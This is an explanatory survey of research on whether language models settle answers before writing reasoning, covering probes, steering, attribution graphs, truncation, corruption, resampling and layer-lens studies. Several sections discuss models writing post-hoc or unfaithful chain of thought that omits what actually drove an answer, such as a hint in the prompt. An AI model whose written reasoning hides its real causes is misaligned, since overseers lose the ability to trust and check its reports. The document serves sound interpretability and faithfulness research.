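# Whether language models settle their output early and rationalise it afterwards

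## What does it mean for an output to be decided early?

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, and when given a question they often write reasoning steps before the answer. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether models reach their answers through these steps, as readers naturally assume, by editing the steps and by measuring activity inside models while they run. In a fair number of cases, they could read the answer from the internal activity before the model had written any steps. It is an open question whether the steps in those cases still contribute to the answer or only justify one the model had already reached. People disagree partly because they mean different things by "decided" and "early".

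A language model processes text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. In each run, it takes all the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a *forward pass*, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred passes.

In each pass, the model runs through a stack of *layers*, usually a few dozen. For each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and after the last layer the model turns the vector at the newest position into probabilities for the next token. Layers also carry information from earlier positions to later ones, never the other way. Each pass therefore produces a visible token and internal activity that later passes can use, so the model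 can work out a result while reading the question and use it in the answer without ever writing it down. Researchers call a pattern in this activity a *feature* when it stands for a recognisable concept, such as "rabbit" or "implausible".

*Written reasoning*, which most papers call chain of thought or CoT, is the text of intermediate steps before the final answer. An *instruction-tuned* model is trained to follow requests, and it writes a few sentences of reasoning when a prompt asks for them. A *reasoning model* is trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good results), to write long reasoning before it answers. This training favours text that helps the model reach a right answer, so a reasoning model's answers are likely to depend more on its written reasoning, though this isn't guaranteed.

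### Early in the layers, early in the text

An output can be decided early in the layers or early in the text. In the first case, a middle layer already favours the token that the last layer will put out in the same pass. The model writes nothing between those two layers, so this finding concerns only how a single token is produced. In the second case, the model's activity already carries the output well before the model writes it. For example, the activity at the end of the question, before any reasoning exists, already carries the answer that will appear a hundred tokens later, or a rhyme word is in place before the model has written the line leading up to it. Only the second case can make written reasoning a rationalisation, because only then is there reasoning between the early state and the output.

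Being early in the text is easy to confuse with being early in the layers because every measurement is taken at both a token and a layer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) read every layer at one token, the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:", and then used the layer that best predicted the final answer. Their result therefore concerns an early point in the text, whichever layer that was. A claim that an answer is "present by layer 20" gives a reader little information unless it also names the token.

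### Predictable, causal, fixed

A traveller asks a model, "My train leaves at 14:50 and takes an hour and 35 minutes. Will I arrive before 16:30?" The model writes that 14:50 plus an hour is 15:50, that another 35 minutes makes 16:25, and that 16:25 is before 16:30. Then it answers yes. The claim that this answer was decided early has three versions, which differ in strength.

In the weakest sense, an output was decided early if someone could have predicted the yes from the model's activity at the end of the question. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activity, and score it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Cox and colleagues tested five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question and got an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. But a person can also work out the yes from the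 question alone, so a successful prediction may only show that the question contains enough information to determine the answer, even if the model hasn't reached it yet. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the answer, such as the journey being short.

The next claim is that the early activity causes the answer, so changing the activity while keeping the question the same changes the answer. Researchers usually test this by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activity while the model runs. *Attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of which features influenced which on a single prompt, can also provide evidence. The term *early commitment* belongs at this causal level because it refers to an internal state that causes the final output and is present before the text that appears to lead to that output.

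Causal influence comes in degrees. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered reasoning models that were choosing whether to call an outside tool, and flipped the behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. Both ends of that range count as causal, so a causal claim needs to include the flip rate. The timing of the steering also matters. Cox and colleagues added their vector at every token after the prompt, including those in the answer, and they leave open whether this changed an early decision or partly influenced the answer as the model wrote it.

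The strongest claim is that the early activity fixes the answer, so that nothing written later would change it. The same experiments include a counterexample. One of the four tasks was to spot anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima who speaks into his iPhone. The probes were nearly perfect on this task, with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. Cox and colleagues then took 50 correct answers from each model and replaced the reasoning with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. Between 52 and 78% of the answers changed. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis instead, only 2 to 14% changed. They describe such an answer as formed beforehand but "held defeasibly", meaning that it can still be overruled.

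So a claim that an answer is "fixed" should specify which influences would leave it unchanged. On these questions, a model that writes its own reasoning nearly always gives the answer its early activity predicted, while a model with someone else's bad argument in its context usually follows that argument. Even when the model writes its own reasoning, "fixed" is a little too strong, because software samples each token according to its probability, and a very likely answer may not appear.

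### The possible routes from question to answer

Below, Q is the question, R the written reasoning, A the answer, and D an internal decision, meaning whatever state inside the model settles the answer. Calling D a decision doesn't imply intention or awareness, and D doesn't have to look like an answer. For their plausibility task, Cox and colleagues think a model is unlikely to have a feature for "my answer is A". They think it more likely that a general concept such as implausibility becomes active and the answer follows from it.

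In the first arrangement, the question Q leads to the reasoning R, which leads to the answer A. The model needs to write 15:50 to get to 16:25, and needs 16:25 to get to yes. In the second, Q leads to an early decision D, which causes both R and A. The model has already settled on yes when it starts writing, and it writes a sum that fits. R and A still agree because D causes both, but the final yes doesn't depend on the sum. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first arrangement CoT-as-computation and the second CoT-as-rationalisation. In a mixture, both the reasoning and the early decision affect the answer.

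These arrangements would produce different results if an experimenter interfered with the traveller's sum. She could delete R and make the model answer immediately, or change "35 minutes" in R to "45 minutes" so that the arrival time becomes 16:35.

| Arrangement | R deleted | R altered |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning does the work | Little better than a guess over many such questions | The answer becomes no |
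| Rationalisation | Still yes | Still yes, beneath a sum that points to no |
| Mixture | Usually yes, less reliably | Sometimes no |

The bottom row covers quite varied cases. Deletion tests whether the answer needs R, and alteration tests whether R can overrule D. A model can give opposite results on the two, as happens with the anachronism questions. Judged by deletion alone, those models would look like pure rationalisers, but alteration alone would suggest that they reasoned their way to most of their answers.

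If a model writes its decision before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the decision, because information only flows forward through the text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which deals with models that make decisions from visual input, calls this format "decide-then-explain" and contrasts it with "think-then-act", where the reasoning comes first. Writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that it caused the decision, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an early set of tests on this question.

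Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tried to sort actual models into such diagrams. They had no separate D and used an arrow straight from the instruction to the answer to represent whatever happened inside the model. They tested the arrow from reasoning to answer by corrupting the reasoning and, in some tasks, also supplying perfect reasoning. They tested the arrow from instruction to answer by keeping the reasoning constant and rewording the instruction or adding a wrong suggestion. They counted an arrow as present if accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. Over 24 pairings of a model with a task, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, they found the pure chain 4 times, the common cause 5 times, both arrows 10 times and neither arrow 5 times. They call the last group isolation, meaning that the answer comes directly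 from the question, perhaps from memory, or at random.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from those old models to reasoning models. It found the pure chain in 63% of 30 pairings for reasoning models, compared with 30% of 30 for ordinary models. How a model was trained seems to matter more than whether it is called a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, each showed the pure chain in 83% of their pairings. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output showed it in 50% each, the same as one of the ordinary instruction-tuned models.

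The percentages are less precise than they look, because a significance test turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no. On nine-digit addition, a wrong suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99.6% to 97.8%, while corrupting its steps lowered it to 27.8%. Most people would call that reasoning, but the small first drop is enough for it to count as a mixture. GPT-4 on school word problems is classed as a pure chain in the 2024 paper but as isolation in the 2025 paper, which tried only harmful alterations and had dropped the test with perfect reasoning. Bao and colleagues say that no model was purely one type on any task, which is probably their most reliable finding.

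R also needs some care. A model like DeepSeek-R1 writes a long section of "thinking" and then a shorter set of steps for the user. When Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking on three-digit multiplication, accuracy went from 99.0% to 98.8%; when they randomised the steps, it fell to 65.2%. They left the steps in place when they randomised the thinking, and the thinking may well have produced those steps, so the small drop doesn't show that the thinking had no effect.

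### Post-hoc and unfaithful

*Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning written after the model has already settled on an answer internally. The term concerns whether the reasoning caused the answer, while *faithfulness* concerns whether an account is true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the process, and labelling it "not faithful" doesn't help people judge whether it is good enough to use.

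Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful, or unfaithful without being post-hoc. In the train question, suppose the model adds the hour and then the 35 minutes inside a single pass, arrives at yes, and afterwards writes out the same two additions. The written reasoning is post-hoc, and deleting it would not change the answer, but it accurately describes how the model got there. Now suppose the traveller had added "my brother reckons I'll miss it", and this remark tipped the model into writing 45 minutes instead of 35. The sum then comes to 16:35 and the answer is no. Here the answer depends on the written reasoning, since correcting the 45 would correct the answer, but the reasoning leaves out the remark that caused the error. Lanham and colleagues do maintain that reasoning which is not post-hoc has fewer ways of being unfaithful.

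Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put this into mathematics. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they ask three things of faithful reasoning:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who has read the reasoning has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. To someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer.
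- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They note that the three are logically independent, and in particular that reasoning can be necessary while still omitting something in the prompt that mattered. Reasoning can also be complete in their sense without telling the reader everything important. Once the reasoning states "45 minutes", the answer follows from it and the prompt adds nothing, so the reasoning passes the test even though it never mentions the brother or his remark. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a condition of the same name that this reasoning would fail, because it requires the reasoning to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation.

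Some researchers do not separate the two properties. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists post-hoc reasoning as one of two basic reasons for unfaithfulness, and includes falsehood in its definition, since the steps rationalise a predetermined answer "rather than reflecting the model's actual causal decision process". Barez and colleagues require the conclusion to depend on the written steps, so they would count even the true after-the-fact sum as unfaithful. One paper's rate of "unfaithful" reasoning may therefore include cases that another paper would leave out.

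Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly on questions where they had a strong prior belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common where the belief was weak. Jia and colleagues compared two reasoning models on science questions, using only cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet when the researchers blocked the answer's access to the reasoning, the answer shifted less in Qwen3-8B. They attributed this to a bias in that measure, and a different, gradient-based measure of necessity did rank the models as they expected. Even so, anyone who tested faithfulness only by blocking access to the reasoning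 would have ranked the two models the wrong way round.

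## Which tests can tell a decision from a mere clue to it?

The measurement caused the wrong ranking in that last comparison, and every other method in this field can also give misleading results. For the train question, a method has to distinguish a state that later produces the yes from a mere clue to it, such as the shortness of the journey. Researchers try to do this by reading the model's activity, changing it or tracing its effects, or by editing the text instead.

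### Reading the activity with a probe

The probe that Cox and colleagues used needs little more than averages. They ran each model on 500 training questions, recorded the residual stream at the colon just before the reasoning, and sorted the recordings by the answer the model went on to give. At each layer they then calculated

w = μ_yes − μ_no

where μ_yes is the mean of the vectors from questions that ended in yes and μ_no is the mean from those that ended in no. So w points from a typical "no" state towards a typical "yes" state. A new question with vector x gets the score

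s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when x points the same way as w. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the sum. If μ_yes = (4, 1) and μ_no = (1, 3), then w = (3, −2). A question with x = (3, 1) scores 0.61 and one with x = (1, 2) scores −0.12, so the probe ranks the first as the likelier yes. To get the AUC, the researcher pairs every yes question with every no question and counts how often the yes question has the higher score.

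This subtraction picks up any average difference between the two groups of questions. The model has just read the questions, so its activity carries a lot of information about their wording. If the wording differs between the groups, w will partly reflect that difference.

Suppose a researcher writes 200 yes-or-no questions about train arrivals, half with the answer yes, and accidentally gives most of the late trains long journeys. A classifier that sees only the words and can't do the arithmetic learns that "three hours" usually means no, and reaches an AUC of 0.93. Her probe of the model's activity reaches 0.95. Without the word classifier for comparison, that would look like strong evidence that the model has the answer before it starts writing. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of a yes question and a no question, the probe orders 9,500 correctly and the word classifier 9,300, so access to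 the model's activity gains only 200 pairs. With so few questions, chance alone shifts each score by about 0.02, so the gap may be nothing. The model may still have decided early, since a real decision could also give 0.95, but these questions can't distinguish a decision from a clue.

Text-only classifiers are easy to build. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary, based on how often the word occurs, with rare words given more weight. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. The paper's probe is also a logistic regression, but it uses activations instead of word counts, so any difference in score comes from the input. The paper also tries several text-only classifiers and compares its probes with the best one, which is fairer than comparing them with a weak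 one.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a real case much like the invented one. A probe classified questions as being about something before or after the model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but text features alone reached 94.0 to 95.2%, because the year in the question is nearly enough to classify it. The paper calls this result "not evidence of internals". The result was clearer for predicting whether a model would refuse a question or invent an answer. There the probe beat word counts by 7.4 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among the post-cutoff questions, where all the refusals occurred. Both gaps were about four times the variation between test splits.

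Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier can also show that most of the probe's apparent success could come from the text alone. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) probed Qwen3-8B as it chose whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Before any reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.664 and the text-only classifier had 0.631, with overlapping error ranges. Mendi and Bent had also trained a version of the model to decide at once without reasoning, which let them check that their probe could detect an early decision. For that version, the probe scored 0.997 and the text-only classifier scored 0.621.

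Mendi and Bent also guarded against less obvious ways a probe's score could be inflated. The conversations where the assistant should speak came largely from a different source than those where it should stay silent, so a probe could score well by recognising the source. They therefore repeated the test within groups of similar conversations. They used only the training data to choose the layer, whereas Cox and colleagues chose it by its score on the test questions, which probably raised their figures slightly. Mendi and Bent also trained probes on shuffled labels to see what a probe scores when there is nothing to learn. On a five-way task where blind guessing gives 0.20, these probes reached 0.29, so a probe that scores only a little above 0.20 may not have found any information in the model.

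The model's uncertainty is another possible explanation for a probe's success. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11, but it beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, which scored 0.727, by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). The probe may have been detecting little more than uncertainty.

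Questions with misleading wording can separate a model's understanding from the surface of the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests whose phrasing suggested the wrong kind of task. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the right kind in 79% of cases, compared with about 62% for two of the stronger text-based classifiers. For the train question, the equivalent would be a set of short journeys that arrive late because they start late.

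Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the information is present. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens even if the model did no planning. They also point out that probes can find information the model never uses.

Late in the text, the reasoning itself may reveal the answer, which gives a probe a further clue. The score of Mendi and Bent's probe rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but their text-only classifier was given only the conversation. A fair comparison would give the classifier the reasoning as well.

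### Changing the activity

Steering tests whether the model uses what the probe found. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the residual stream vector h with

h′ = h + αw

and lets the model continue. Usually w is the probe's own vector. The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction, so with w defined as above a positive α pushes towards yes. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed towards the opposite answer, raising the size of α in steps of 2 up to 20.

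A large enough push in any direction can change answers by destroying the model's ability to do the task. A model reduced to guessing between yes and no changes its answer half the time, so guessing alone can produce a flip rate of 50%. For comparison, Cox and colleagues added a random vector r, drawn afresh for each question, with r · w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖. The first condition makes r orthogonal to w, so r doesn't push towards yes or no along w, and the second makes the two pushes equally large. The flip rate for the random pushes did level off at about 50%, and w flipped more answers than r in all the instruction-tuned models.

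A random vector is a weak baseline, though, because almost every random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is meaningless to the model. Cox and colleagues found the widest gaps between w and r in their larger models, and they attributed this to r working less well there rather than w working better.

A stricter control is a vector built in the same way from an unrelated task and scaled to the same length. For the train question, this could be the yes-minus-no vector from questions about good manners. If it flips as many answers as the train vector, both are probably pushing the model towards "yes" in general. Cox and colleagues shuffled whether (A) or (B) meant yes, but this only rules out the simpler possibility that w represents the option's letter.

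Raising α further doesn't make the test more sensitive. The later layers learned to work with vectors of a certain size and kind, and a large push takes h outside that range. At α = 12, one of the Qwen models produced the non-word "choyevness" in its justification, and as α grew, more outputs contained no answer that the software could read. Cox and colleagues left out any setting with fewer than 20 readable outputs. At high α, the flip rate therefore describes only the readable outputs, which may not be typical. The results are most informative if w flips answers at low α and r does not.

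Even if the push flips the answer and the controls don't, the vector could still stand for a clue that the model uses. If w in the train example mostly means "short journey", then pushing against it may make the model write a longer journey into its sum and reach "no" as a result of that sum. Cox and colleagues considered this explanation, but they cite cases where the steered model wrote correct premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them, so the written reasoning could not have produced the flip. Those cases are good evidence that the push can bypass the text, though only for the examples where they occur.

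Where a push is applied matters as much as its direction. Cox and colleagues applied theirs only after the prompt, so they never changed the activity at the colon, the only place where the probe had found the answer. A flip may come entirely from the pushes at the final answer, so it can't show that the early state determined the answer. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the push before the final-answer phrase. They also argue, reasonably, that the direction w came only from activity before the reasoning, so a direction that affects the answer exists at that point.

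To test the early state itself, a researcher would add αw only at the colon. If the answer flipped, she could check whether the effect had passed through the written reasoning by adding αw at the colon again while feeding the model its original reasoning word for word. If the answer still flipped, the effect did not have to pass through the text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, came close to the first half of this design when they studied rhyming poems. They steered at one token at a time, and only steering at the line break before the second line made a difference.

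A failed attempt at steering is hard to interpret too. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe for anachronisms scored above 0.9, but pushing along its vector had no more effect than a random push. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models' answers depend more on the written reasoning, but they also accept that their steering method may not suit these models.

### Tracing effects with attribution graphs

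Probing and steering require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. An attribution graph traces an output back to whatever contributed to it, so it can reveal something nobody had thought to test.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a stand-in for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, which reproduces their output from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features at layer ℓ read the residual stream x at that layer:

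a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

W_enc is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The stand-in's version of the MLP output at layer ℓ then adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of all earlier layers:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′ ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

Training reduces the gap between ŷ and the real output and penalises the use of many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released by Anthropic in October 2024, has 30 million features. Researchers label each feature mainly by looking at the texts that activate it.

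The stand-in is a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a small 18-layer model, using prompts where that model predicted the next token correctly but not too confidently. The stand-in and the model had the same most likely next token about half the time. To study a single prompt, they correct the stand-in by adding *error nodes*, which carry whatever the features did not reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that each token position takes information from the same earlier positions, in the same proportions, as in the original run. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

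Freezing also makes the effects between features simple to calculate. The direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight that connects them, and the effects arriving at a feature add up to its input. Each effect is an arrow in the graph. Because a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, software prunes those that contribute little to the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researchers group related ones by hand for the published diagrams.

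Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote Austin. A direct route from Dallas to Austin works alongside this two-step route. The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

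The swap is the more convincing check. Suppressing features could spoil an answer in many ways, but random damage would hardly ever produce the capital of the state the researchers had swapped in. Hanna and Ameisen saw a similar contrast when they applied such graphs to open Qwen3 models and repeated their tests with randomly chosen features. Setting random features to zero sometimes hurt performance, but amplifying them didn't improve it. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence when it produces a specific new output or corrects a wrong one than when it only spoils a correct one.

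Some checks are bound to succeed because the technique holds activity at preset values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features below that layer automatically match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues call the validation trivial in such cases and give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also warn of "mechanistic unfaithfulness", where the stand-in model contains a chain of several steps that the original model does not.

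"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from those successes. It adds that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. A clear graph of early commitment therefore shows that it can happen, but counting such graphs can't show how often it does. A graph with no sign of early commitment is only weak evidence that none occurred, since the relevant activity may sit in an error node, which nobody can interpret.

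The treatment of attention leaves a larger gap. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N has already been written, and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects where attention goes, which the method leaves out. Their interventions also keep attention fixed, so they wouldn't reveal the effect. This matters for detecting early commitment because an early decision could act by directing attention to whatever in the question supports it, and could then be missing from the graph.

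### Editing and resampling the text

The tests on text need no access to a model's internals, so outsiders can run at least some of them on commercial models. In forced answering, the researcher stops the reasoning partway through, or before it begins, and adds a phrase that prompts the model to answer. She repeats this at several points to find where the answer stops changing.

An unchanged answer shows that the model can reach it without the missing text, but not that the model had already settled on it. The added phrase starts new forward passes, and the model may work out the answer in those. For a question as easy as the one about the train, the model may have settled on "yes" only after it was asked for an answer.

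A changed answer is just as ambiguous, because cutting the reasoning makes the model continue a text it would never have written. Without reasoning, Mendi and Bent's base model chose to speak in nearly every conversation, including 98.9% of those where it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it spoke in 23.2% of those. Removing the reasoning therefore switched the model to a different and much worse way of deciding, whatever the reasoning had contained.

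To measure how much the content mattered, they compared two changes. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the raw effect therefore came from disturbing the format. They estimate the content's contribution as the difference of 12.6 points, which is too large to be chance. Nearly all the changes went from silence to speaking, so decisions to speak had little room to change, and their stability is weak evidence of whether the reasoning supported them.

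Small differences in prompt format can also affect the results. When Cox and colleagues measured accuracy without reasoning, they removed the reasoning from the four worked examples in the prompt. In their deletion test, which replaced the model's own reasoning with an ellipsis, they left those examples complete. They think this probably made the deletion test easier, since the examples still showed how to approach such questions. A model might therefore appear to need its reasoning in the first test but not in the second.

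One test is to corrupt the model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes to match. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 edit each model's own reasoning while keeping its style and length. They told it to change as little as possible, for example by adding a negation, and never to state the answer. These rules make the edited text more plausible, but it is still *off-policy*, meaning that the model being tested didn't write it. If the answer follows the edited text, then an argument in the context can influence the answer, but the model's own reasoning may or may not have the same influence. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake internally.

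Resampling tests a model's reasoning without inserting text that the model didn't write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one piece of reasoning is too small a sample, because the same model could have written many others in response to the same question. To resample, a researcher keeps the text up to some point and lets the model write the rest many times. Suppose 80 of 100 continuations end in yes when they start just after a certain sentence, and 78 of 100 do when they start just before it and the model writes something different there. The sentence then made hardly any difference to the answer, however important it sounds. If the researcher wants reasoning with a particular property, she can draw continuations until one has it instead of writing it herself. Macar and colleagues found that off-policy edits, which insert text the model didn't generate,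 had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling.

Resampling can also mislead. A continuation chosen for one property may differ from the others in several more, any of which could have changed the answer. If the researcher removes an essential step, the model may write it again two sentences later, and the step can then look useless. *Thought Branches* examines this last problem directly.

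Resampling also can't identify an early decision just by showing that the outcome was certain. If all 100 continuations from the end of the train question finish with yes, the model may have settled on the answer before writing the first word, or it may have settled nothing beforehand and worked the sum out correctly every time.

These methods fail in different ways, so it helps to combine them. A strong case for an early decision would need to show that a probe at an early token predicts the answer clearly better than the question's text does, and that steering the activations at that token alone changes the answer when control vectors don't.

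| Method | What it can show | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activity at a token carries information about the output | The wording of the question may carry it too |
| Steering | Activity along a direction affects the output | Damage from a large α, or pushes applied too late in the text |
| Attribution graph | Which features contributed to one output | The stand-in may work differently, and attention is unexplained |
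| Forced answering | The model can give the answer without the missing text | It may work the answer out on demand |
| Corrupted reasoning | The answer follows the written text | The model would not have written that text |
| Resampling | How far a passage shifts the spread of answers | Reliable reasoning is as predictable as an early decision |

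## Within a single forward pass, what do early layers fix and what do later layers change?

When the model answers the train question with "yes", the residual stream at that position passes through perhaps 32 layers, and "yes" may become the leading candidate at layer 12 or only at layer 31. Studies of the intermediate layers can show when a single token becomes settled.

### Reading a guess from a middle layer

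The last step of a pass multiplies the final vector by a table of learned weights, the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that last step to the vector h_ℓ at a middle layer ℓ:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(h_ℓ)

Norm rescales the vector, as the model does before its last step. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so using the logit lens is equivalent to skipping what the remaining layers would have added. The token with the highest score is the provisional guess at that layer.

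The trouble is that W_U learned to read the last layer, and middle layers may store the same information in a different format. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show a passage on which the logit lens finds nothing sensible in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last read. Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, translates the vector first:

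TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The tuned lens has a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer, trained to bring the prediction from that layer as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. On the same passage, it gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens had failed.

But a lens trained to predict the output may itself compute an answer that the model hasn't reached yet, and probes carry the same risk. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. So the logit lens may date a decision too late, and the tuned lens too early. Neither lens shows which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10,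 and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

### How many early guesses survive

Later layers replace most of the first layers' guesses. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models as they continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those common guesses and nearly all first-layer guesses of rare tokens. Overall, they found that later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of early guesses. Even the guesses that remain may not be early decisions, because always guessing "the" would sometimes match the final prediction.

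It isn't clear that the model guesses anything at layer 1. The vector there contains hardly any context, so a lens that must predict the output from it does best by predicting common words. The guess may therefore come from the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated the predictions. This makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of the lens's training, but the model may still have no candidate output at that layer.

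How early a token settles depends on the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, words like "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When a fact took three tokens to state, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. For example, once a model has written "New" as the location of the Statue of Liberty, "York" and "City" are easier to predict.

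Gupta and colleagues found that, on questions with fixed options, the models first collected the valid options and chose among them only in later layers. They checked this by *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run into another. They copied activity from a question with the answers "positive" and "negative" into the same layer of a run on a question with the answers A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one.

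Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that the choice itself happens abruptly. They told four instruction-tuned models to give only the letter of the answer, used 100 questions from each of four datasets, and ranked the letters at every layer with the logit lens. Their "hard decision layer" is the one where the option that eventually wins makes its biggest climb in average rank. These are the results on common-sense questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%:

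| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

Even a model that improves gradually has some layer where accuracy rises most, so finding such a layer proves little. Better evidence is that Qwen's jump is large and occurs at the same layer in all four datasets. In Llama, however, accuracy rose by another 17 points after the jump, so later layers must have changed at least 17 of the 100 answers. On graduate-level questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 41% after the jump to 32% at the end, although with 100 questions some of that drop may be noise.

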